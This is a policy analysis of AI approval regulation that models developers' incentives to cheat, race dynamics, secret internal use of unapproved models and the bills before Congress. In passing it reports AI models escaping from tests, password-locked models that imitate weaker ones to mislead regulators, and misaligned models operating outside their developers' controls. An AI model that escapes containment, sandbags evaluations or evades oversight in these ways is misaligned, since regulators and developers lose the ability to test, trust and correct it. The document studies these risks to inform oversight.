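Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) and a Reuters report by Seetharaman describe the August delays. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) and *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) describe the September delays.

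OpenAI appears to have made all of these decisions itself. A White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the August delay. OpenAI said that Astra had played no part in the break-in, so it might have lost some of the time anyway. The September cancellation set the company back, but by November it had released a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors dislike open-ended lawsuits. It had also signed a binding agreement with California's attorney general in 2025 so that it could restructure as a for-profit company. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) notes that this agreement requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. The committee is a check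 of sorts, but OpenAI supplies its members.

Other developers may respond to the case by disclosing less. When KQED reported on the break-in in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed models escaping from a test. KQED noted that the silence of Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies does not show that their models have stayed contained. OpenAI could hardly have hidden this incident for long, given Hugging Face's announcement. But a developer whose agents escaped without anyone outside noticing would see that OpenAI's admissions had ended up in a complaint. The FDA faced a similar problem when it declined to promise leniency to drug companies that confessed to fraud.

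### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026 both companies began to give outsiders much closer access. For an earlier test of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had only ten business days of access, along with a questionnaire, benchmark scores and an interview, and Anthropic could edit METR's summary. Anthropic could veto publication of a review of another part of the August risk report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic asked for no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

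On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. The company gave up its veto over their reports but kept the right to require narrow redactions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes OpenAI's November agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

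METR's study of research acceleration at Anthropic shows what an outside evaluator can learn when a developer gives it internal access. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It accepted no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. METR could see when unreleased models had become available to most Anthropic staff, which it could not have learned from public launches alone. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but said that 1.3 or three times would not have been surprising.

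Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing details that could help other developers go faster, which is a plausible reason. Drug companies also send trade secrets to the FDA, but the FDA can act on evidence that the public never sees, while METR can only publish its opinion.

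Anthropic could also decline individual requests from METR, and METR neither requested nor received the unreleased models for its own testing. Under similar terms, an FDA inspector could review a company's records but could not test its drugs.

METR also depends on the developers to invite it back, whereas in drug approval the company depends on the regulator. An evaluator in that position has a reason to be gentle, particularly if its reputation rests on access that others lack. METR's criticism of the August report is a good sign that this has not silenced it so far. Speaking out will be harder when an evaluator's conclusion threatens an important release.

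### Inferring behaviour without a gate

American developers have not needed any approvals, so their record can't show whether the need for later ones would keep them honest. Neither Meta's conduct over LMArena nor OpenAI's cancelled release is evidence for or against that incentive. The two episodes do give some idea of how developers behave when the only pressure comes from customers, courts, investors and their own staff. They sometimes hold back a model even when doing so hurts them, and at other times present results in the most flattering way they can defend.

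The known cases are also a skewed sample. OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of them partly because they publish more and give more outsiders access. A ranking of developers by number of known incidents could easily make the most secretive company look the best behaved. This problem is worse for AI than for drug fraud, because FDA inspectors visit companies even when they don't want to be inspected.

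Requiring approval before release would probably change some of this conduct more than the rest. A missing safety report is easy to notice, so developers would probably stop leaving them out if a regulator refused to review applications without one, much as drug companies include their trials in applications. Selective presentation and vague frameworks would be harder to stop. They worked for drug companies and car makers that did need approval, and AI developers would have more to gain from them if approval depended on the result.

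Illinois may provide the first useful comparison between what AI developers report about themselves and what their files contain. Its law takes effect in January 2027, but audits do not begin until 2028, so developers will report for a year without being audited. If auditors also examine the 2027 records, they could measure how far the reports differed from the files, including at companies that have never invited an outside evaluator.

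## Whether fast AI competition strengthens or weakens the incentive

In *Certified Safe*, Cole Salvador argues that if the United States required approval before a developer could release a frontier model, fast competition would give developers a strong reason to comply. A drug company needs new approvals partly because its patents expire, while an AI developer would need them because a better model appears within about a year. If the regulator caught a developer misbehaving, it might make that developer's later approvals stricter, slower or more expensive, and the developer could soon fall far behind its rivals. Salvador concludes that firms are likely to attempt evasion only in "extraordinary circumstances".

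He does not say what those circumstances would be, but he strongly hints at them a few pages earlier, where he warns that firms may have good reason to break the rules and hide it, especially as "immensely valuable AI" comes closer. He also rates how serious each obstacle to approval regulation is. He thinks regulators could easily prevent a company from secretly training a large model, and he is unsure how much of a problem faked test results would be. He calls deploying a model without approval a "deep" obstacle, meaning that approval regulation cannot succeed without significant further work on it. He writes that secret use inside the company would tempt developers most when very valuable AI seems imminent.

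Salvador's two claims are consistent if the approach of very valuable AI counts as an extraordinary circumstance. But then the incentive to comply would be weakest when models are most capable, which is when a regulator would need it most.

### How quickly rivals overtake a model

Salvador wrote in 2024 that no lead in frontier AI had lasted longer than a year. He noted that the best model of 2021, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and that by late 2023 a model one-fortieth its size outperformed it on a common test of knowledge. Opponents of approval cite similar figures. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* says models often "come and go in just 10-15 months".

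New versions now arrive faster than that. OpenAI gave a small group of partners access to GPT-5.6 in late June 2026 and had released GPT-6.2 Astra by November, despite delaying its own work several times in between. A developer can keep selling an older model after releasing a new one, so the time between releases is shorter than a model's selling life.

The gap between rivals is harder to estimate. In June 2026 Anthropic said that many other companies might have models as capable as its restricted Mythos models within six to 12 months, according to a blog post, *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026). Anthropic was forecasting its own lead, and the forecast was about many companies, so its closest rival could catch up sooner.

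Developers have also committed themselves to selling many more models. Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, so the commitments equal about 12 years of revenue at that rate. Anthropic can hardly pay for them with the models it sells today.

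The third quarter also gives some idea of how much falling behind hurts a developer. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals' that quarter, and that its growth slowed. The company's revenue still rose by 45% in those three months. He mentions other possible causes of the slowdown, including seasonal demand, so weaker models may explain only part of it. Being a few months behind the leader evidently does some harm, but it doesn't have to be ruinous while the market is growing this fast.

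### An invented AI developer

The earlier compliance inequality, G < p × (F + N × c), lets us compare Salvador's developer with the invented drug company. Suppose the developer also expects to earn $3 billion from each model, but over nine months instead of 12 years. Suppose also that if it is caught cheating, the regulator takes three months longer to review each of its next four models.

| | Drug company | AI developer |
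|---|---|---|
| Profit on each product | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| Selling life | 12 years | 9 months |
| Delay to each later product | 6 months | 3 months |
| Loss on each later product (c) | $125 million | $1 billion |
| Expected loss on four products, with a 50% chance of detection | $250 million | $2 billion |

The developer's expected loss is eight times the drug company's, although the delay is only half as long. The loss also comes sooner. If the developer's next four models come three months apart, discounting at 10% a year reduces its loss only to about $1.9 billion, whereas the same discounting cut the drug company's loss by more than a third.

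A model's short selling life makes delay more expensive because the model is assumed to earn the same total profit as a drug. The developer earns $333 million a month and the drug company earns $21 million, so each month of delay costs the developer 16 times as much. If models sold for nine months but earned no more per month than drugs, fast competition would not make delay any more expensive. The assumed profit is at least plausible for a leading company. Mowshowitz reports an adjusted operating margin of 11% for Anthropic's third quarter, which implies a profit of about $600 million a month on everything it sold.

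A developer can keep selling its previous model while it waits, so the formula probably overstates the loss in that respect, but it understates the loss if customers who leave during the delay never return.

An expected loss of $2 billion deters the developer only if it expects to gain less than that from submitting false data. If its model is safe and false data would only bring approval forward by three months, the gain is $1 billion and the developer should comply. If the model has failed its safety tests, the gain depends on how quickly the regulator discovers the fraud. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the regulator discovers it after three months and withdraws the model. The developer earns $1 billion if that happens and the full $3 billion if it doesn't, so its expected gain is $2 billion, the same as its expected loss.

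If discovery takes more than nine months, the model has already reached the end of its selling life and the developer keeps the full $3 billion. Cheating then pays unless the regulator can also impose a fine of more than $2 billion. Even so, the developer has much less reason to cheat than the drug company did. By hiding a failed trial, the drug company would have gained more than eight times what it expected to lose on later approvals, while the developer would gain only one and a half times its own expected loss. On these numbers, Salvador is right that fast competition strengthens the incentive to comply, provided that the competition continues.

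### If the race has a finish

Now suppose that the developer expects one company to build, within a year, an AI so capable that nobody else can catch up. It also expects the regulator to take two years to discover any cheating, which would be quick compared with the seven years Volkswagen's software went undetected. By then, the developer will have won or lost the race. If it has lost, its later models will be worth little, and if it has won, waiting for approval will do it little harm. N therefore no longer matters, and the expected loss on later approvals falls from $2 billion to zero.

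Meanwhile, the gain from cheating has grown. If winning is worth $200 billion and cheating raises the developer's chance of winning by five percentage points, G is $10 billion. Delays to four models would cost the developer $4 billion, so the threat of delay would be too weak to deter cheating even if the regulator were certain to catch it in time. Existing fines would not make up the difference. The EU's maximum fine would be about $2 billion for a company with annual revenue of four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

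No company knows when or whether such a race will end. The table shows the expected loss on later approvals if the race has a fixed chance of ending each year. It assumes the four later models would come soon after the discovery.

| Chance each year that the race ends | Expected loss if discovery takes three months | Expected loss if discovery takes two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $2 billion | $2 billion |
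| 20% | $1.9 billion | $1.3 billion |
| 50% | $1.7 billion | $500 million |
| 90% | $1.1 billion | $20 million |

A regulator that discovers cheating within three months keeps more than half of its threat, even if the developer is 90% sure that the race will end within a year. If discovery takes two years, the regulator loses three quarters of its threat even when the developer sees only a 50% chance of the race ending within a year. The regulator can do little about a company's beliefs, but it can try to discover cheating sooner.

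### Models of AI races

The best-known model of such a race is *Racing to the Precipice* by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016). Salvador cites it in an earlier version when he warns about the temptation to cheat. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between zero and μ and chooses how careful to be on a scale from zero to one. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. The winner's level of care is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. The model also includes enmity, e, which measures how much a team minds if a rival wins.

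If the teams know nothing about their own skill or anyone else's, each chooses a level of care equal to

μ ÷ (n × e)

where n is the number of teams and the maximum is one. With μ and e both set at 1, two teams each choose 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Less enmity makes all of them more careful.

If every team can see the others' skill, the leading team sets its care level to its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, e. With an enmity of 1, a team that is ahead by 0.1 chooses a care level of 0.1. If it were more careful, the second team could overtake it by taking more risk.

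*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), reaches a more mixed conclusion about information. In their model, two states that learn about each other compete less if they are far apart in the race, and more recklessly if they are close. They also find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves a state's chance of victory.

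Neither model tests the future-approval incentive. In *Racing to the Precipice* the teams race only once, so no team has a later product for a regulator to delay. Salvador assumes that there will always be another AI model to approve. His argument and the race model therefore differ mainly in whether the race ends. A developer might comply for years, as Salvador expects, and then behave as the race model predicts once it thinks the end is near. A regulator that had seen only the years of compliance could easily trust the developer too much.

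Enmity also complicates the worked example, which counts only money. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. After the share sale, a company formed by Anthropic's seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote through a share that carries no economic rights. Founders with a mission may refuse to cheat even when cheating would be profitable. But founders of any company may also think their rivals are reckless and see losing the race as a disaster for everyone, in which case a $2 billion loss would do little to deter them.

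### Using an unapproved model inside the company

A drug company earns nothing from a drug it cannot sell, but an AI developer can profit from a model it never releases, because the model can help build the next one. Salvador describes how a company might do this under an approval regime. The regulator supervises the training of a new model, and as soon as training ends, the company secretly copies the model and gives the copy to its engineers.

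Developers already rely heavily on their own models. Anthropic told investors that its models write a "large and growing share" of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if this fails.

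AI companies in the United States can currently deploy models internally that are stronger than the ones they release. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had no current plans to release a model it called Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra at the time. An analyst known as ChrisGPT told Axios that if other companies slowed down and Anthropic did not pause internally, Anthropic would probably be the first to reach AGI, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. This is one commentator's guess, but managers at a rival company could easily have thought the same.

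The advantage of secretly using a new model before it is approved depends on how much the model speeds up research. If it doubles the speed, a company that uses it does six months' work in three months, while a company that waits for approval does three months' work. The difference is probably smaller in practice, because the company that waits still has its previous model. But if the extra progress produces a better model sooner, and that model speeds up research further, a short period of secret use could give a company a lasting lead.

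A regulator would have to decide whether its approval covers internal deployment. If it covers only public release, a developer whose release is delayed can keep using the unapproved model to build its successor. The developer loses sales but does not fall behind technically, so the penalty is weaker than Salvador suggests. If approval also covers internal deployment, a delay holds up research as well as sales. This stronger penalty gives developers more reason to comply, but they also gain more from secretly using an unapproved model, which customers could not notice.

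Official tests might not reveal whether a company has submitted its best model or a slightly weaker one. Axios quotes Anthropic as saying that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models. A regulator with similar tests could have the same problem. *Certified Safe* also cites research showing that developers can potentially "password-lock" a model so that it imitates a less capable one until someone enters the password. A developer could use this to mislead a regulator, as Volkswagen did with software that recognised emissions tests.

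### How secret use might come to light

Salvador mainly answers the problem of unapproved deployment by arguing that a company must first train the model, which is hard to hide because only a few data centres can train a frontier model. When he wrote, a 2023 executive order required companies to report the location and computing power of the largest data centres, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Salvador also suggests audits of data centres, identity checks on customers who rent computing power, and chips that record how their owners use them.

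These measures would help much more against a company that trained a model in secret than against the one in Salvador's example, which trains its model openly and breaks the law only afterwards. To catch that company, inspectors would need to know which model its computers were running. Training runs may also become harder to spot. Salvador cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. After two years, a developer could match today's models with an eighth of the computing power, and a regulator that watched only for the largest runs would miss that developer's run.

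Employees are more likely to know what happens after training. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly called for a right to warn about safety concerns. Salvador recommends legal protection and rewards for people who report violations. He points to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which by his account awarded whistleblowers more than $500 million in 2021.

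An offence is much more likely to be reported when many people know about it. If 50 engineers use an unapproved model, and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it within a year, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. With ten engineers, the chance is 18%. In a real workforce, these decisions are less independent, because colleagues reassure one another and many of them own shares in the company. At Volkswagen, many people knew about the software for years before one of them told a regulator.

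If AI agents do most of the research, a company needs fewer engineers to use an unapproved model, so fewer people might witness it. Nolan reports that Anthropic also warned investors that it could lose visibility into its own operations as it relies more on Claude, and that misaligned models might operate outside its intended controls. An unapproved model could therefore be in use even if no manager decided to break the law. The threat of slower approvals would still give managers a reason to prevent this, but it could not deter the model.

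Rivals have a strong reason to expose a cheat, since each gains when a competitor's model is delayed. At first, Mylan's private investigator did more than the FDA to uncover the generic drug scandal. AI companies can test each other's public models for signs of product substitution, and they hire each other's engineers. They cannot easily see what a rival uses internally, though a sudden run of improvements might make them suspicious.

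A suspicious rival could start using its own unapproved model instead of reporting what it suspects, particularly if it expects an investigation to take two years and the race to be over in one. To make reporting the better choice, a regulator would have to investigate quickly and protect the informant's trade secrets.

### Rivals that need no approval

A regulator can only delay companies under its authority. If every competitor goes through the same review, each model is released later but also replaced later, so no model loses time on the market. But a foreign competitor that needs no approval can release its next model on schedule, which shortens the time a reviewed model has to sell. In the invented example, an ordinary three-month review would then cost an honest developer $1 billion on each model. A nine-month review, one month shorter than the FDA's goal for a standard drug application,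 would cost it the entire $3 billion.

An honest developer that expects to earn nothing from its later models has nothing to lose from a bad record. Volkswagen was in the same position with its diesels. A slow regulator could therefore destroy the incentive it relies on, even if it catches every cheat. Salvador considers delay a deep problem for a different reason, which is that the United States might lose its lead over China.

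Foreign competition can also make developers fear a penalty more, as long as the ordinary review is short. If the review takes two weeks and a bad record adds three months, nearly all of the delay depends on how the developer has behaved. The extra wait for dishonest developers deters dishonesty, while the ordinary wait that every developer faces only reduces the value of approval.

The regulator could ban unapproved foreign models from its own market. That would protect domestic sales but not sales abroad, and it would not slow a foreign company's research. After the United States lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models in the summer of 2026, Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute, a nonprofit, said it was still unclear how the government would handle equally dangerous Chinese models with weaker safeguards, according to The Express Tribune's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's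 Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026).

### Whether a regulator would delay an important model

Those restrictions are the best available evidence of how an American government behaves when it holds back a valuable model. Two weeks after the order of 12 June, the government let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. OpenAI also delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request, so for a short time officials were holding back the newest models of two leading developers.

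Access to Fable 5 returned 19 days after the order. A suspension that long would cost the hypothetical developer about $210 million, roughly a fifth of what it would lose from a three-month delay. The early exception for trusted organisations resembles the FDA's practice of exempting drugs that patients cannot do without. The exception reduced the harm to users, but probably also the cost to Anthropic.

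The government's terms for lifting the controls are closer to Salvador's idea than anything else in American AI policy. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for its future models. He reserved the right to require a licence again if the company broke its commitments. Anthropic's access to the market thus depended partly on its conduct. Critics complained, however, that the government's choice of trusted companies was unfair and not transparent.

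The government has also given up models that its own agencies used. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nextgov reported in June that parts of the National Security Agency had lost access to Mythos 5 amid the dispute. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, describe the model as focused on cybersecurity. Officials were evidently prepared to lose a useful tool in a dispute over its use. They might be less willing to lose one because its developer had falsified a safety test, especially if the model seemed to work well.

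The economic objection to delay would be stronger than it usually is for a drug. The essay against an FDA for AI argues that holding back a frontier model could slow progress across the economy. It also reports that Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said the administration was considering requiring advanced models to be "proven safe" before release, like drugs. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, then stressed the president's support for innovators over bureaucracy, which the essay describes as a subtle retreat. A regulator that proposed a three-month delay as a penalty could expect the same pressure from customers and from the developer's allies in government.

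How much the public would lose without a model depends on the alternatives. If two rivals sell models that are nearly as good, most customers can switch and the effect on the economy is small. But when one developer is a year ahead, nobody can replace its model, and a foreign government may be catching up while it is unavailable. The FDA's treatment of Ranbaxy and AveXis is consistent with this.

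Close competition therefore helps the regulator, because delay hurts the offender more and everyone else less. But it also raises the temptation to take risks, as the race models show. A developer that cheated its way to a long lead would no longer face close competition, so it would be harder for the regulator to penalize than any of its rivals.

### What to measure

Several of the quantities in this argument are measurable, though mostly by people with access to a developer's records.

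| Quantity | How to measure it | The incentive is stronger when |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly profit from the newest model | Company accounts | It is high |
| Ordinary review time | The regulator's records | It is short compared with the model's selling life |
| Extra delay for offenders | The regulator's records | It is long and predictable |
| Time taken to discover secret use | Test exercises and past cases | It is short compared with the time left in the race |
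| Research speed-up from unreleased models | Evaluators inside the companies | It is small |
| Customers' ability to switch to a rival | Independent tests and customers' behaviour | They can switch easily |

How long it takes to discover secret use probably matters most, because a long delay lets the developer keep its profits and may outlast the race. A regulator could measure this delay without waiting for a real offence. It could arrange with a company's senior managers to run a harmless model labelled as an unapproved one. The regulator would not tell its own inspectors or most of the company's staff, and would count the weeks until someone noticed or reported it.

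Nobody can measure how much of the race is left. A developer's spending is an ambiguous clue to what its managers expect. Anthropic's $800 billion in computing commitments could mean that the company expects to sell new models for many years, and so has a great deal to lose from a bad record, or that it is betting on reaching far more capable AI before its rivals do. How developers treat their next unreleased models would be more useful evidence. If they begin to keep their best models for their own research even when they could sell them at a large profit, they probably value the lead more than the sales, and a regulator that can only delay sales would have little hold over them.

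## Proposals to approve frontier AI models and how they treat a firm's record

For an approval requirement to give AI developers the incentive that Carpenter and Ezell describe, the regulator would have to treat a developer's next model differently after catching the developer in misconduct. *Certified Safe*, Cole Salvador's plan for such a regime, explains at length how a model would pass but gives much less space to how a violation would affect the developer's later applications. The proposals now before Congress differ on whether developers would need approval at all.

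### Salvador's certification scheme

Salvador adapts the FAA's procedure for aircraft designs. He imagines a Federal AI Administration that oversees any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The developer consults the agency while still planning the model and reports how much computing power it expects to use. If the total exceeds the threshold, the developer needs permission to start training.

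The risk of theft is one of his main reasons for proposing approval at such an early stage. A trained model is essentially one computer file, and a foreign government that copied it would gain nearly everything the developer had paid for, even if the model never went on sale.

To get permission, the developer must describe the model, its training data, its security and its safety measures, and predict how capable the model will be at several points during training. A board of officials and independent experts examines the predictions. If the model then proves much more capable than predicted, the board can demand tighter security or pause the training. A developer that overestimates the model's capabilities has to pay for precautions it does not need.

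The agency could learn a lot about a developer's reliability from these predictions, because each one proves right or wrong within months. But the developer itself runs the tests during training, so the agency would have to repeat some of them to verify the reported results.

While training continues, the agency and the developer agree on the requirements the model must meet and on a test for each one. Aviation has a long code of such requirements. For example, an airliner's emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. Unusual designs must meet extra conditions, and the Airbus A380 had 32. AI has no comparable code, so Salvador suggests starting with broader principles. The requirements would depend on how the developer plans to use the model, and he would require approval for internal deployment too.

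Agreeing on the tests early makes it harder for a developer to choose a flattering measure later. Salvador weakens this protection slightly by letting results from late in training shape the plan, because the developer may then know how its model performs before agreeing to the tests.

Once training ends, the developer runs the tests and argues that the model meets each requirement. Agency staff watch some of the experiments and repeat a sample of them. Salvador suggests not telling the developer which experiments are in the sample. The staff have full access to the model and can also run their own private tests.

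The more tests the agency repeats, the more likely it is to catch false results. Suppose a developer runs 60 tests and falsifies three. If the agency repeats 12 at random, it has a 49% chance of picking at least one of the false results. If it repeats 30, the chance is 88%. If the developer falsifies only one result, the chances are 20% and 50%. The agency also has to be sure that it is testing the model the developer will use, which Salvador considers an unsolved problem.

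If a model fails a requirement, the developer can offer more evidence, change the model and repeat many of the tests, or accept limits on its use. When the agency is satisfied, it issues a document listing the permitted uses, and every other use is illegal. Further tests, incident reports and inspections follow. The developer does not have to renew the approval regularly, but the agency can suspend or revoke it, or fine the developer.

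The scheme's board decides how closely to supervise each project, partly according to the developer's experience. Salvador also writes that developers that neglect their safety measures might face "enhanced scrutiny in future certification attempts". He does not specify which offences would bring this scrutiny or how long it would last.

### The proposals in Congress

Three major proposals were before Congress at the start of December 2026, and none is law. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, and Representative Lori Trahan has revised her FRONTIER Act. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would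 let the government block dangerous ones. All three would leave stronger state laws in place.

The MONITOR Act is the closest to drug approval, because a developer would need permission to release an advanced model. In September, Schiff also supported requiring independent monitors inside all AI companies (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, twice as long as the hypothetical developer sells each model.

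Hashim and colleagues call the revised FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the original version in July. According to a *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, that version covered developers that had trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations.

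Private auditors had a central role in that version. Sexton (2026) explains in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, that an auditor who found an imminent risk of catastrophe had to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. But nobody had to decide before release whether the model was safe enough, so the July bill did not create approval regulation in Carpenter and Ezell's sense.

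TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes Anthropic's own draft bill, which the company has circulated and Politico obtained in October. The government could block a model only if the model might cause at least $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure about 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would report such risks within 72 hours of finishing an assessment, and the developer could pay them. The department would then have to persuade a federal judge to stop the release.

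A company spokesperson told Politico that the draft contained "sensible policies". Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. The draft would in fact prevent every other federal agency from suspending such a model.

The table compares these proposals with Salvador's scheme. A dash marks a question that only the proposal's full text can settle.

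| Proposal | What needs approval | Who decides | Internal deployment | How violations come to light | Effect on later approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Certified Safe* | Training and each kind of use | Agency board | Covered | Repeated tests, inspections, incident reports | Closer scrutiny possible, but no fixed rule |
| MONITOR Act | Release of advanced models | Government, with a new Commerce regulator | — | Government evaluations | — |
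| SAFE AI Act | — | Government, with a new Commerce regulator | — | Government evaluators inside companies | — |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Nothing, but the government can suspend or restrict a model | Commerce secretary | Orders can apply during development | Private auditors, confidential reports | No later approvals to affect |
| Anthropic's draft | Nothing, but the government can ask a court to stop a release | Federal judge | — | Private evaluators | No later approvals to affect |

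Senate leaders have been negotiating a separate bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes and would let the government block some releases. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September and still disagreed about who should run the tests.

The power to block a model does not by itself give developers a reason to comply now to help win future approvals. Under the July FRONTIER Act or Anthropic's draft, a developer caught lying could release its next model without approval, unless officials found a new danger in it. Under the MONITOR Act, the developer would have to return to the regulator, which could review the new model for longer or ask for more evidence.

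### Regulating the developer instead of each model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a law should cover large AI developers rather than models above a certain size. The law might apply to a developer once its yearly spending on AI research or computing power passed a set amount. The United States already regulates insurers and financial companies this way. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American firms at the frontier.

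They object to size thresholds mainly because the computing power used to train a model is an increasingly poor guide to what it can do. They give the example of OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, which performed better when it spent longer reasoning about each question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at programming but would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold of 10^26 operations in a proposed California law.

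The total is also hard to define. A law would have to specify whether the total includes failed training runs or the computing power used to generate training data. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers could use such ambiguities to keep their models just below the limit.

A size threshold therefore weakens the future-approval incentive. If a developer can build its next four models below the threshold, it will not need approval for any of them, and N in the compliance inequality falls to zero. Salvador would let his proposed agency change the threshold and make exceptions for unusual models, but a developer might still expect to avoid the approval requirement.

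A law that covers the developer would also apply to a company that keeps its best models for its own research and has no application pending. Ball and Ramakrishnan want regulation to cover a developer's activities as a whole, including how it protects its algorithms and watches for sabotage by insiders.

However, they do not take a position on what developers should have to do. If the law required only disclosure, a developer would have no approval to lose. The future-approval incentive would survive if good standing brought a large advantage. Suppose developers in good standing could release a model after a two-week check, while others waited three months. The hypothetical developer earns $333 million a month, so losing its good standing would cost it about $850 million on each model.

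Regulating the whole company also has drawbacks. An order suspending everything a developer sells would harm so many customers that officials might never issue one, much as they have avoided excluding large drug companies from Medicare. A spending threshold would miss a small firm that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model. The law would also have to count the combined spending of a corporate group, or a large developer could avoid the threshold by dividing its work among subsidiaries.

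### Lessons from medicines

The FDA's Application Integrity Policy warns drug companies in writing that false data in one application can halt review of their others. An AI regulator could go further and fix the consequence in advance. For instance, if a developer falsified a safety test, the agency might have to repeat every test on that developer's next two models. Managers could then estimate how much delay they would risk by cheating. The delay would also be easier to defend than a punishment, as it is when the FDA checks suspect data.

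A fixed deadline for reviews could cancel this penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body, must evaluate a model before release, but the developer may release it anyway if CAISI does not finish in time. The paper concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to carry it out. If both could release their models at the deadline, a dishonest developer would wait no longer than an honest one. The law could avoid this by pausing the deadline while CAISI checks results from a developer with a record of submitting false data.

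Any penalty also needs a defined end. Of the five firms most recently added to the FDA's list of frozen applicants, the first to be removed had spent about 18 months on it. In that time the hypothetical AI developer would lose $6 billion in profit and fall two generations of models behind, and it might have no later approvals worth protecting when it returned. A regulator would probably also hesitate to impose such a penalty, so the regulator needs a faster procedure. It could ask for an outside check of the developer's other results, the removal of those responsible and a clean set of repeated tests, all within a few months. Sexton similarly recommends that any decision to block a model be time-limited and as reversible as possible.

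Drug companies have often been slow to finish studies they promised to do after approval, so Congress now lets the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval. Salvador's scheme applies the same principle before training, when the developer must show that its safety measures are already in place. It relies more on promises after release, when the developer must report incidents and help with further tests. The agency could require the reporting system to be running, and inspect it, before approving the model.

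The regulator also needs penalties it can use without taking a popular model away from everyone. Salvador's agency can impose fines, and it could use its list of permitted uses to stop a developer from adding customers or entering a new market while existing customers kept access. The July FRONTIER Act let the commerce secretary restrict a model as well as suspend it. Anthropic's draft, as reported, has a gap because a developer that hid a risk of $500 million in damage would be below the threshold for blocking its model, even if it had lied about the test.

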